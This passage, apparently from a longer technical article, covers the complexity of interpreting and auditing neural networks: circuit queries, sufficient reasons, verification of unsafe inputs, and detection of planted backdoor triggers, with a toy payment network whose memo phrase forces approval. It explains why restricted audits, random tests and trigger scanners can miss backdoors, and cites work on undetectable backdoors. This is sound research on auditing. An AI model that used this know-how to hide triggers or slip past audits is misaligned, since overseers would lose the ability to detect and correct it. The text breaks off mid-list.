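# Restricting interpretability and audit questions to ones that can be answered efficiently

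## What is asked of a model, and how the difficulty of a question is measured

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. An audit has a narrower aim: someone examines a model, with or without access to its internals, and decides whether it has a stated property, for instance that no input makes it produce dangerous instructions. Both involve answering questions about a model, and theoretical computer scientists have worked out how much computation many of those questions need. For several that safety assessors would most like to settle, no known method is both always right and fast enough for a large network, and under standard assumptions none exists. Researchers have responded by restricting, for example, the wording of the question or the range of inputs until they find an efficient method. The answer to the restricted question may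 or may not still be useful for assessing safety.

### A small network and three questions about it

Most of the theory concerns feedforward networks, in which values pass through a stack of layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the result, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which computes max(0, z). Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain such networks as components. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) therefore consider the hardness results in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* relevant to neuron-level work on transformers as well.

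Imagine a tiny ReLU network that approves or refuses payments. It has three inputs, each 0 or 1: v (the account is verified), s (the sum is small) and p (the memo contains a certain phrase). Three hidden units compute

- a = ReLU(v + s − 1)
- b = ReLU(p)
- c = ReLU(v + s + p − 2)

and the network approves the payment if a + b + c is at least 1. Unit a carries the intended rule, since it is positive only for a small payment from a verified account. Unit b approves anything that contains the phrase. The phrase is a trigger, an input pattern that forces a chosen output whatever the rest of the input is, and a model with a planted trigger has a backdoor. Unit c adds nothing, because whenever it is positive a and b are too.

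Complexity theory applies only to queries, which are precisely stated questions with defined correct answers. Suppose someone worries that the network could "ever" pay an unverified account. To turn this worry into a query, they have to define "ever", "pay" and "unverified". The query could then be whether there is an input with v = 0 for which the network outputs approval. The answer is yes, and one such input is v = 0, s = 0, p = 1. This translation is easy here but much harder for a language model, because someone must first define what counts as a dangerous output.

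An input query is a question about which parts of an input account for an output. The network approves v = 1, s = 1, p = 0, and the first two values form a sufficient reason for the approval because together they fix the output whatever p is. Neither does so alone. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with an imagined journal that rejects papers by machine, where a sufficient reason might be that the paper has more than ten pages and a font below 11 points, regardless of its content. The query takes a network, an input and a number k, and the answer is yes if there is a sufficient reason with at most k features.

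A circuit query concerns a network's internal components. A circuit is a subset of these components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, and it is faithful over a set of inputs if it gives the same output as the whole network on each of them. One such query is whether some circuit of at most u neurons is faithful on a given input. In the payment network, unit a (with its connections to the inputs and the output) is faithful on all four inputs that lack the phrase. It is not faithful on v = 0, s = 0, p = 1, because a alone would refuse the payment and the whole network approves it. An analyst who examined only inputs without the phrase would therefore have an account that is correct for every case examined but omits the backdoor.

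Some audit queries don't require access to a model's internals. An auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs may ask whether some pattern of at most k input values forces approval. In the payment network, the answer is yes for k = 1, because p = 1 forces approval. The difficulty of such a query is measured by the number of submissions as well as by computing time. Eight submissions cover every possible input to the payment network, but a network with 300 binary inputs would need 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90.

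The circuit example also shows the difference between local and global queries. A local query concerns one input or a finite list of inputs, while a global query concerns every possible input. A local query can still take a lot of computation. For example, finding a sufficient reason is a local query because it explains a single output, but the reason must guarantee that output for every way of filling in the remaining features.

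### "There is" and "for all"

Complexity theory classifies queries by how fast the work needed to answer them grows with the size of the network and the question. A query is tractable if some algorithm answers it in time that grows at most polynomially with that size, and P is the class of tractable yes/no problems. Running a network on one input is in P and takes about one multiplication per weight.

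NP contains the questions of the form "is there an x such that ...", where x is short and anyone can check it in polynomial time. The question about unverified accounts is in NP because anyone can check a proposed input by running the network once. It is still in NP when inputs are real numbers. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and once these states are fixed, the network is linear, so a standard method called linear programming can find a suitable input if there is one. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, traces this argument and its extensions to a theorem that Sontag proved in 1985.

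The "for all" questions, such as whether every input with v = 0 leads to refusal, belong to coNP, where a no answer has short evidence. Questions that combine "there is" with "for all" can belong to Sigma-2-P, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. An example is whether there is a pattern such that the network approves for all values of the other features. Theorists believe this class is harder than NP and coNP, because checking a proposed pattern is itself a "for all" problem. The class #P covers counting questions, such as how many of the four inputs with v = 0 the payment network approves. It approves two, so an unverified payment would have an even chance of approval if the other two features were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, which is not true of real payments.

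A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

| Question about a ReLU network | Form | Complexity | Result from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do at most k changes to this input alter the output? | there is | NP-complete | Barceló and colleagues |
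| Do these features suffice for this output? | for all | coNP-complete | Barceló and colleagues |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | there is, for all | Sigma-2-P-complete | Barceló and colleagues |
| How many ways of filling in the other features lead to approval? | how many | #P-complete | Barceló and colleagues |
| Is there a circuit of at most u neurons faithful on this input? | there is | NP-complete | Adolfi and colleagues |
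| Is there one faithful on every input? | there is, for all | Sigma-2-P-complete | Adolfi and colleagues |
| Is there a trigger, built from a fixed set of values? | there is, for all | Sigma-2-P-complete | Wurm |

Some hard questions become manageable when one quantity is small. Suppose an analyst has a list of suspect neurons and wants to know whether the output on a given input survives the removal of any set of up to k of them. Adolfi and colleagues show that this problem is coNP-complete. But trying every subset of h suspects takes at most 2^h runs, however large the rest of the network is. That is about a million runs for 20 suspects and about 10^18 for 60. Such problems are called fixed-parameter tractable, which means that any part of the running time that grows faster than a polynomial depends only on the chosen quantity. The choice of quantity matters, because finding a small faithful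 circuit stays hard even for networks with few layers.

### Why danger is easier to prove than safety

A witness is a single piece of evidence that settles a question and is easy to check. One bad input is enough to show that a model is dangerous. Anyone can rerun the model on v = 0, s = 0, p = 1 and see the approval, without trusting the auditor or knowing how the auditor found the input.

Safety has no such general-purpose evidence. Some networks probably have short safety proofs (if the weight on p were zero, a few lines would prove the payment network safe). But if every safe network had a short, quickly checkable proof, NP would equal coNP, which few complexity theorists believe. So when a search finds no bad input, there may be none, or the search may have missed it. Random testing does limit how common bad inputs can be. If a million random tests produce no failures, a failure rate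 above a few in a million is unlikely. But a trigger of 40 particular bits appears in about one random input in 10^12, so those tests would almost certainly miss it, and whoever planted it can still use it deliberately.

Even when a trigger exists, there may be no short proof of it, because the pattern has to work for all values of the other features. In practice, the hard part is finding the pattern, and the formal classification probably overstates the difficulty of checking it. An attacker will accept a trigger that nearly always works, and testing it on a few thousand random values of the other features is enough to confirm that it does.

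### What a hardness result rests on

Hardness here is worst-case, meaning that no efficient algorithm is correct on every network. The proofs build special networks that encode logical formulas, and networks produced by ordinary training may be easier. Wurm grants that a Sigma-2-P-complete problem can have easy instances. Lance Fortnow goes further in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He writes that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could work well on all the cases people care about.

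Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis because nobody yet knows enough about trained networks to assume a helpful structure. They add that existing circuit-finding methods often disagree with one another or return unfaithful circuits, which they read as a sign that real networks are not especially easy. This is suggestive at best, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem. They have a stronger argument against another common hope, that full access to a network makes the problem feasible. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), by the same three researchers, proves that being able to observe and alter every part of a network does not make basic circuit-finding queries feasible, even approximately. Worst-case analysis also matters if an adversary built the model, because the adversary can try to make it a hard case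 even if typical models are easy.

The results also depend on unproved assumptions, above all P ≠ NP, which was still an open question in early December 2026. Fortnow predicts in his post that no human or machine will prove it in his lifetime. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, but it does not imply P ≠ NP. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that his confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% during the autumn, then rose to 96% after the November proofs.

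The dip followed the refutation of a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH held that 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem of whether some assignment makes a logical formula true, takes time exponential in the number n of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it, and Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it independently. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent in OpenAI's running time as roughly n log log n / √(log n), which grows only slightly more slowly than n, so the running time is still far from polynomial. The refutation changes nothing for an auditor in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

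The refutation of ETH does not affect completeness for NP, coNP, Sigma-2-P or #P, which never depended on it. Other work did use ETH to bound running times, and *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recovers many of those bounds, with slightly smaller exponents, using a weaker hypothesis from 1990. The claim that a small parameter fails to help rests on the assumption that FPT ≠ W[1]. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) compares the role of this assumption to that of P ≠ NP. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], so refuting ETH removes one argument for the assumption but does not disprove it.

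None of these hardness results relied on the 3SUM or all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses, which concerned the exact exponent for problems already in P. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses the same month. There was also less evidence for them than for P ≠ NP. Gasarch counted fifteen to twenty problems whose difficulty is tied to that of 3SUM, in an old draft that he published after the refutation in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). By comparison, a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would bring all of NP into P.

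### What can give way

If the full question is out of reach, something in it has to give. There are five candidates.

- The question. Instead of the smallest faithful circuit, an analyst can settle for a quasi-minimal one: a faithful circuit with at least one component whose removal is known to break it. Adolfi and colleagues find such circuits for a single input in polynomial time. On v = 1, s = 1, p = 0 the units a and b together qualify, with a as the breaking point and b as a passenger.
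- The model. A developer can choose a type of model for which the question is easy, which Barceló and colleagues take as a formal sense of "more interpretable". An analyst can also study a simpler replacement network that imitates part of the original.
- The inputs. The check can cover a list or a limited range. If it covers only payments without the phrase, the payment network refuses every unverified account.
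- The family of models considered. An auditor may assume that the output depends on v and s alone. Four submissions then pin the model down completely, and if none of them contains the phrase, the backdoor stays hidden.
- The auditor's own search. The developer can hand over the model's structure or a proof of some property, and the auditor only has to check it.

Each restriction should be judged by whether a model with a serious safety problem could still pass the restricted check. The payment network passes two of the checks just listed. Those checks may still be useful, because some unsafe models will pass any check that can be run efficiently. It matters more which unsafe models pass, and whether ordinary training, or someone with a motive, could plausibly produce one.

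## Why checking a network for unsafe inputs and hidden triggers is hard

Theorists prove that a question about networks is hard by building a network whose behaviour encodes the answer to a logical problem they already accept as hard. A fast method for the network question would then solve the logical problem quickly. Wurm bases several results on one such construction, which is small enough to work through by hand.

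### A network that counts satisfied clauses

The logical problem is satisfiability. A formula consists of clauses, and each clause joins up to three literals (variables or negated variables) with "or". The question is whether some assignment of true (1) and false (0) makes every clause true. Take the formula

(u or v) and (u or not v).

Setting u = 1 satisfies both clauses whatever v is. If u = 0, exactly one clause holds, because exactly one of v and not v is true.

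The network has one input per variable. Its inputs can be any real numbers, which is awkward, since u = 0.7 means nothing in logic and might produce an output that no assignment could. The construction has three steps:

1. For each variable the network computes a "true" signal and a "false" signal. The true signal of u is 2·ReLU(u − ½) − 2·ReLU(u − 1). It is 0 up to u = ½, climbs to 1 at u = 1 and stays there. The false signal is the mirror image, 2·ReLU(½ − u) − 2·ReLU(−u), which is 1 at u = 0 and falls to 0 at u = ½.
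2. For each clause the network adds up the signals of its literals and caps the sum at 1, by computing ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) for a sum s. A clause with two true literals therefore counts only once.
3. The output is the sum over all clauses.

With n variables and m clauses this takes 4n + 2m + 1 units, or 13 for the example. The outputs are:

| | v = 0 | v = ½ | v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
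| u = ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| u = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of satisfied clauses. For other real inputs, the output is at most the number of clauses satisfied after rounding each input to 0 or 1 (with ½ going to 0). This is because each literal in a clause that is false after rounding had a signal of 0 before rounding, so the clause contributed nothing, and every other clause contributes at most 1.

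### Checking a region for unsafe inputs

Suppose the example network controls a machine and any output above 1.5 is dangerous. An assessor wants to know whether the output stays at or below 1.5 for every input. It doesn't, because the input u = 1 gives an output of 2.

For a formula with m clauses, the threshold is m − ½. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the network outputs m on that assignment and exceeds the threshold. If none does, every assignment leaves at least one clause false, and by the rounding argument no real-valued input gives more than m − 1. So the network is safe exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, and a fast verifier that was right about every network could quickly decide whether a formula is satisfiable.

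This makes the safety check at least as hard as any problem in coNP. Like other "for all" questions, it also belongs to coNP, so it is coNP-complete. The result predates this construction, and Wurm credits Katz and colleagues and Sälzer and Lange with classifying the opposite question of whether a ReLU network can reach a given output.

Most practical verification concerns a small region of inputs. A robustness check, for example, tests whether the network's decision stays the same for every input within a distance ε of a given one, such as a photograph. In the worst case, a small region is no easier to check than a large one, because a network's builder can scale up the first-layer weights until even a tiny region covers every assignment. But a small region makes checking much easier for networks that weren't built to be difficult.

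### Searching for a trigger

Suppose the network refuses a request if the count is above 1.5 and approves it if the count is below 1.5. An attacker controls u, and whoever submits the request supplies v. The value u = 0 is a trigger for approval, because the count is then at most 1 and the network approves the request for every v.

In the general problem, the auditor receives the network, the input positions that an attacker could overwrite, a finite list of values that can go there, and a target decision. The auditor must determine whether some choice of values for those positions forces the target decision, whatever the rest of the input is. Wurm proves that this problem is Sigma-2-P-complete.

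The proof starts from a standard complete problem for that class. A formula's variables are divided into two groups, the u's and the v's, and the problem is to decide whether some setting of the u's leaves no way to satisfy the formula with the v's. In the example, u = 0 does this. The proof then builds the counting network for the formula and lets the attacker write 0s and 1s into the u positions. If a setting of the u's makes the formula unsatisfiable, the count is at most m − 1 for every choice of the remaining inputs, so the network always approves and the setting is a trigger. Otherwise, some choice of the v's brings the count to m and the network refuses that request, so the setting is not a trigger. The triggers are therefore exactly the solutions of the logical problem. Deciding whether a trigger exists is also in Sigma-2-P, because confirming a proposed trigger is a coNP check of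 the kind in the previous subsection.

Under a standard assumption, no scanner that makes only polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier can find every trigger, even if the verifier is perfect and answers instantly. Each call tests one candidate trigger, and k binary positions allow 2^k candidates, which is about a thousand for 10 positions and about 10^12 for 40. An auditor who chose each call based on earlier answers might need far fewer calls. But if a polynomial number always sufficed, trigger detection would belong to P^NP, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with the help of an NP solver. Since trigger detection is complete for Sigma-2-P, all of Sigma-2-P would then fall into P^NP, and so would the classes above it, which are defined by longer chains of "there is" and "for all". Few theorists expect this collapse of the polynomial hierarchy.

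Existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse search for candidate triggers heuristically and then test them. This can work well on many models, but failing to find a trigger doesn't prove that there isn't one. Exhaustive search is an option when the patch is small and the auditor knows where it would be. If the patch could be any 10 of 300 inputs, there are about 1.4 × 10^18 possible sets of positions, even before counting the values those inputs could take. An image scanner that looks only for small square patches has far fewer positions to check.

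Even an exact check can miss a hidden trigger, because the formal definition requires the trigger to work on every input. An attacker could add a single exception, and the check would correctly report that there is no trigger meeting the definition. Pham and Sun, whose method Wurm discusses, avoid this by asking whether any trigger of a given shape reaches a given success rate, which is closer to what an assessor wants to know. They combine random sampling with computed bounds on the network's behaviour.

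### Triggers with in-between values

The hardness proof relies on the attacker choosing from a finite list of values. Consider the one-clause formula (u or not u or u), which is always true. Its network has a single input and a threshold of ½. At both permitted values, 0 and 1, the count is 1 and the network refuses the request, so it has no backdoor. But at u = ½, the true and false signals are both 0, so the count is 0 and the network approves. A scanner that searches over all real numbers would report u = ½ as a trigger.

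Many trigger-reconstruction methods search over real numbers because they follow gradients. They often "reconstruct" triggers that nobody planted, and Wurm suggests that the in-between values may be one reason. This suggestion rests on the constructed example, not on an experiment. It is most plausible for discrete inputs, such as yes/no fields or words, since a gradient search can end up between two words. It is less convincing for images, because a pixel with 256 brightness levels can come within 0.002 of ½. The one-clause network would still approve that value, so the trigger would be real.

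An exhaustive search of the continuous space would produce false alarms but miss no triggers, because every discrete trigger is also a point in that space. For safety, false alarms are the better error, and an auditor can test one by rounding the reported trigger to permitted values and running the network. Gradient searches are far from exhaustive, so they can also miss real triggers. Nobody knows whether the exhaustive continuous search is as hard as the discrete one. It is in Sigma-2-P, but the hardness proof above doesn't apply because the attacker can set a variable to ½ instead of choosing a truth value.

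### Fairness, privacy and faulty weights

Wurm classifies several other properties that a regulator or security team might want to check. All the entries below concern ReLU networks.

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does the score never fall when a given feature rises? (monotonicity) | coNP-complete |
| Does the decision stay the same when only a protected attribute changes? (counterfactual fairness) | coNP-complete |
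| Is the output independent of the private inputs? (non-interference) | coNP-complete |
| Do all inputs that give a certain output lie close together, so that the output reveals the input? | coNP-complete |
| Do two groups of inputs produce nearly the same range of outputs? | second level ("for all, there is"); completeness open |
| Can changes to at most k weights, chosen from a fixed grid, repair an unsafe network? | in Sigma-2-P; completeness open |
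| Can small errors in the weights cause an unsafe output? | complete for the existential theory of the reals |

The hardness proof for monotonicity reuses the clause counter. Let g be ReLU(count − (m − 1)), which is 0 everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable and reaches 1 somewhere if it is satisfiable. Add an input t between 0 and 1 and let the network output ReLU(g − t). If g is always 0, the output is always 0 and never falls. If g equals some positive c at some input, raising t from 0 to c lowers the output from c to 0. Checking monotonicity therefore decides satisfiability. Rules in credit scoring and insurance pricing can require a risk score not to fall when a risk factor rises, which is one reason to use models that are monotone by construction.

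To check non-interference, an auditor can run two copies of the network with the same public inputs but separate private ones, and use a verifier to check whether their outputs ever differ. This needs no new solver, but it's the wrong test for most trained models. If the private feature correlates with anything useful in the training data, the output will usually depend on it slightly, and the model fails the test by a margin too small to matter. It is more useful to check whether the outputs for two groups are nearly the same, but as far as anyone knows, that is one level harder.

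Faults in the weights, such as those caused by memory errors, deliberate bit flips or imprecise analog chips, raise a separate difficulty. Each unit computes a linear function of its inputs when the weights are constants, but if the weights are unknown, a signal that passes through two layers is multiplied by two unknowns, and the equations become polynomial. A network can then encode constraints such as x·y = 1. Deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution is the defining problem of the existential theory of the reals, a class that contains NP and is probably larger.

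Checking for weight faults is this hard even in networks without ReLU units, where questions about inputs are easy. More precise hardware doesn't help, since the proof holds even if the permitted error per weight shrinks as the network grows. The proof does need some stored weights to appear in two places in the network, as they do in the convolutional layers of image models. The case where every weight appears only once is open, and so is the case of a single faulty weight. Tool builders can't extend today's exact verifiers to weight faults just by treating the weights as extra variables, because the linear encodings those verifiers use would have to grow faster than any polynomial, unless the larger class equals NP.

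### What the hardness of checking a policy implies

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) applies the same kind of argument to an AI system's policy, the rule that maps its inputs to its actions. The argument takes a formula over m yes/no variables and constructs a policy that acts safely on every assignment that makes the formula true and unsafely on the others. This policy is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for all 2^m assignments. Deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete, so verifying that a policy is perfectly safe is too.

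The result extends to an auditor who tolerates an error rate below 2^−m. This adds little, because one bad input out of 2^m already produces an error rate of 2^−m, so a tolerance below that allows no failures.

Yao argues that society will demand error rates around 10^−9. This figure falls within the hard range only for small systems, not for any sufficiently complex system, as Yao also argues. It is below 2^−m only for m up to 29, and a policy with 29 input bits has about 540 million possible inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all. For more complex systems, 10^−9 lies above the range that the proof covers, and about three billion random tests without a failure would establish it with 95% confidence, provided that the tests resemble the inputs the system will meet and no adversary chooses those inputs.

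The paper also concludes that safe AI through machine learning is logically impossible, but the complexity result does not support that. Like the other hardness results, this result rules out only an efficient verifier that is right about every policy. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses Rice's theorem to show that the general question is undecidable when inputs and running time are unlimited, but this too rules out only a single method that works for all systems.

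In complexity theory, the worst case is the network that is hardest to check, while an edge case is an input on which a given network fails. Yao conflates the two when answering the objection that worst cases are rare, arguing that capable AI systems search for edge cases and so turn every deployment into a worst case. A system that seeks out rare failures makes it more important to rule them out, but its search does not make its network harder to verify.

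### How well verifiers do on real networks

The best evidence on how hard ordinary networks are to check comes from an annual competition between verification tools. The strongest tools compute bounds on the value of every unit across the whole input region. If the bounds on the output rule out a violation, the property is proved for that region. If not, the tool picks a ReLU unit that could be either on or off within the region, treats the two cases separately and computes tighter bounds for each. The number of cases can double with every such unit, but in practice good bounds often settle a case before every such unit has been split.

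Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for thirteen tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool solves a task if it proves the property or finds a counterexample within the time limit.

| Task | Parameters | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), 5 inputs | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Logical formulas written as networks, up to 100 variables | up to 35,000 | 100 of 100 |
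| Sentence classifiers, with rephrased sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 178 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifiers trained to be verifiable, hard cases | not listed | 38 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 of 200 (overall winner: 123) |

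These are good results for a problem with no efficient general method. When researchers first checked the aircraft networks, some tasks took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve every aircraft task within a limit of about two minutes. The team behind the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, designed the TinyImageNet, CIFAR-100 and vision transformer tasks and left out cases that a simple method can prove, so success rates on an unselected set would be higher. In an earlier test on the classifiers trained to be verifiable, α,β-CROWN attempted 60,000 unselected tasks with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It ran out of time on 5% of all tasks and on 14% of those for the worst network.

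The logical formulas directly test the theory, since they use an encoding much like the one above. Four tools solved all 100 formulas. This is weak evidence that they could solve larger ones, because dedicated satisfiability solvers easily handle random formulas with 100 variables.

"Solved" properties include those the tools showed to be false. For the sentence classifiers, the tools found counterexamples to 662 of the 1,080 properties. Those classifiers also work on numerical summaries of sentences that a separate language model computes, and the check doesn't cover that model. The perfect score on vision transformers came from ACT, a tool that finished tenth overall and gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. The task's designers had removed nearly all images for which they could find an attack, so a tool that wrongly declared a property safe was unlikely to be caught.

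The larger limitation is that the properties cover a narrow range of inputs. For image classifiers, they cover only small changes to one picture. Some tasks cover every possible state, but only for control systems with two to six state variables. Trigger detection would be much harder for these tools. To test even one candidate patch, a verifier would have to consider every image that contains it, with everything outside the patch free to vary. Finding a trigger means determining whether there is a patch that works for all such images, and no task in the competition has this combined "there is, for all" form.

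Language models are even further from being verifiable. The transformers in the competition have two or three layers and fewer parameters than the smallest image classifiers in the same table. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that verification research on transformers has focused on robustness to small changes and offers no guarantees about rare events. Existing methods for estimating how often a language model shows some rare behaviour do not guarantee accurate estimates.

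### Random noise and deliberately hard networks

One possible explanation for the solvers' success is that hard networks depend on exact coincidences among their weights, which ordinary training never produces. If so, adding a little random noise to the weights should make any network easy to check. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programming is slow on specially built problems but fast on average once noise is added to them.

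*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that exact verification remains hard when an adversary picks the network and random noise then shifts every weight and constant. The clause counter from the start of this section might not work under such noise. It gives m for a satisfiable formula and can give m − 1 for an unsatisfiable one, and with thousands of clauses the combined noise could be much larger than this difference of 1.

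Soltanalian therefore starts from formulas in which either all clauses can be true at once or at most nine tenths can. Telling these two types apart is also NP-hard. In a modified counting network, the highest output is at least m/60 above the safety threshold for one type and at least m/60 below it for the other, so the gap widens as formulas get longer. The total effect of the noise also grows with m, but it stays well within the gap at the chosen noise level of 2^−11 (about 0.0005, for weights between −1 and 1). The chance that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% for the shortest formulas in the proof.

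If an exact verifier were fast on average over the noise, every problem in NP would therefore have a fast randomised algorithm, which few theorists think possible. The proof uses simple networks with one hidden layer, in which each hidden unit has at most three inputs.

Soltanalian notes that the result does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Training doesn't start from an adversary's design, so the proof doesn't contradict solvers' record on trained networks. It does show that an auditor who adds this much noise to a suspicious network before verifying it has no guarantee that the check becomes easy. The auditor would also be checking a slightly different model from the one the developer will deploy.

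The competition gives some idea of how well solvers perform on networks deliberately made difficult. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided units. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and one other tool solved all 120 tasks in a set that mixed original and rewritten networks, with extra time for the rewritten ones. The tool that placed third overall solved 78% of them.

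Another set, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual gradient-based attacks, so it is the competition's closest test to a search for a planted unsafe input. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples across 60 tasks and gave one incorrect answer. The third-placed tool found 7. An auditor who relied on gradient attacks alone, or on a weaker verifier, could easily have judged most of these networks safe.

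*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can detect. This is a more serious form of sabotage than rewriting a network or hiding a counterexample from gradient attacks.

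## Finding the circuit behind a behaviour: hard questions and easier substitutes

Even a perfect verifier could determine only whether a network misbehaves on some input. To judge whether the behaviour will recur elsewhere, or to remove it, an assessor also needs to know which parts of the network produce it. Adolfi and colleagues formalise this problem as a set of circuit queries and classify each by how hard it is to compute. Most are intractable, but a few weaker queries have fast algorithms.

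### What an assessor can ask about a circuit

In the payment network, any one of the hidden units a (the intended rule), b (the phrase) and c (redundant) is enough for approval. The network approves both a plain payment (v = 1, s = 1, p = 0), for which only a is positive, and the same payment with the phrase added, for which all three units equal 1. The circuits below list only hidden units, because every circuit must keep the inputs and the output.

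- A sufficient circuit is one that is faithful when the analyst sets all other units to zero. For the plain payment, a is sufficient. A small sufficient circuit is a short description of how the network can produce a behaviour, and an assessor can run it alone to predict the output on the inputs it covers.
- An ablation query looks for a few units whose removal from the whole network changes the output. Removing a is enough to stop the plain payment. Such a set gives the assessor a switch for the behaviour.
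- A clamping query looks for units that change the output when the analyst holds them at a fixed value. With b held at 1, the network approves every payment. Clamping can therefore expose units that would force a behaviour.
- A patching query looks for units that carry a behaviour from one input to another. The analyst records their values on one input and copies them into runs on other inputs. Copying b from a payment with the phrase makes the network approve payments it would otherwise refuse. Assessors could use such units to steer or edit a model.
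- A necessary circuit shares at least one unit with every sufficient circuit. For the payment with the phrase, each of a, b and c is sufficient alone, so only all three together are necessary. Removing a necessary circuit is certain to change the output, because nothing sufficient remains.
- A robustness query asks whether the output survives the removal of any k suspect units. Approval of the payment with the phrase survives the loss of any two units. The answer tells an assessor how much redundancy supports a behaviour.

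Analysts use patching partly because zero is an arbitrary value. If a unit is never near zero in normal operation, setting it to zero may put the rest of the network in an unnatural state, and the resulting circuit can then misrepresent what the unit does.

Each of the first five queries is a search for a set below a given size. Without that limit, finding a sufficient circuit is trivial, because the whole network is a sufficient circuit.

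| Query | One input or a finite list | Every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Small sufficient circuit | NP-complete | Sigma-2-P-complete |
| Number of sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Small set to ablate or clamp | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Sigma-2-P |
| Small set to patch | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Sigma-2-P |
| Small necessary circuit | NP-hard, in Sigma-2-P | NP-hard, in Sigma-2-P |
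| Robustness to ablation | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Robustness, few suspect units | fixed-parameter tractable | the same if there are also few input units; otherwise open |
| Quasi-minimal circuit or patch | polynomial | open |
| Neurons that respond to a concept | polynomial | open |

Unusually, the necessary-circuit query may reach the second level of the polynomial hierarchy even for a single input. A proposed set has to share at least one unit with every sufficient circuit, and there can be exponentially many. Robustness over every input also lies in coNP, because one set of removed units and one input are enough to refute it.

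The number of sufficient circuits matters because it indicates how likely a heuristic search is to find one. If there are many, a crude search may be enough.

An analyst can translate an NP-complete query into a satisfiability problem and use existing solvers, which often work well. The query for a circuit that is sufficient on every input cannot be translated into a single satisfiability problem in this way unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

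### Why shallow networks don't help

A short proof in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* shows that the difficulty remains even in shallow networks, which look easier to read. The proof starts from the clique problem, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a graph has k points that are all linked to one another.

In this example, four points are joined by the links 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4, and k = 3. The network has ten units: one input, one unit for each point, one unit for each link, and one output. A link unit is positive only if both of its endpoint units are on. The output is positive if at least three link units are on. When the input is 1, every unit is on and the output is positive.

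A sufficient circuit of at most eight units must include the input, the output and at least three link units, which leaves room for three point units. The three links must therefore form a triangle, because any other three links touch more than three points. The links 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3 form a triangle, so an eight-unit circuit exists. The links 1–2, 1–3 and 3–4 touch four points and would need nine units. In general, a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 units exists exactly when the graph has a clique of size k.

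This network has two hidden layers, one input, one output and no weight above 1, however large the graph is. Even a fast method that worked only for such shallow networks would solve the clique problem. The network also barely uses its input, so the difficulty comes from choosing among the possible subsets of units.

Asking for a very small circuit doesn't remove the difficulty either. Trying every set of 10 units in a network of 10,000 would take about 3 × 10^33 runs. Assuming FPT ≠ W[1], no method confines the explosive growth in running time to the size of the circuit, even if the network is also shallow. Limiting both depth and width helps, but only by making the network small. Adolfi and colleagues prove hardness for sufficient reasons, the input features that fix a decision, even in networks with a single hidden layer.

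### Why approximation fails

Adolfi and colleagues consider five compromises an assessor might accept when looking for the smallest circuit, such as a circuit that is only close to the smallest or a method that is only usually right. They show that, under standard assumptions, none of the five makes the search efficient for sufficient, ablated, clamped, patched or necessary circuits.

1. The method always comes within a fixed number d of units of the smallest circuit. For sufficient circuits, the proof joins d + 1 copies of the clique network's middle layers. If the answer has at most d surplus units in total, at least one copy has none, and that copy solves the clique problem exactly.
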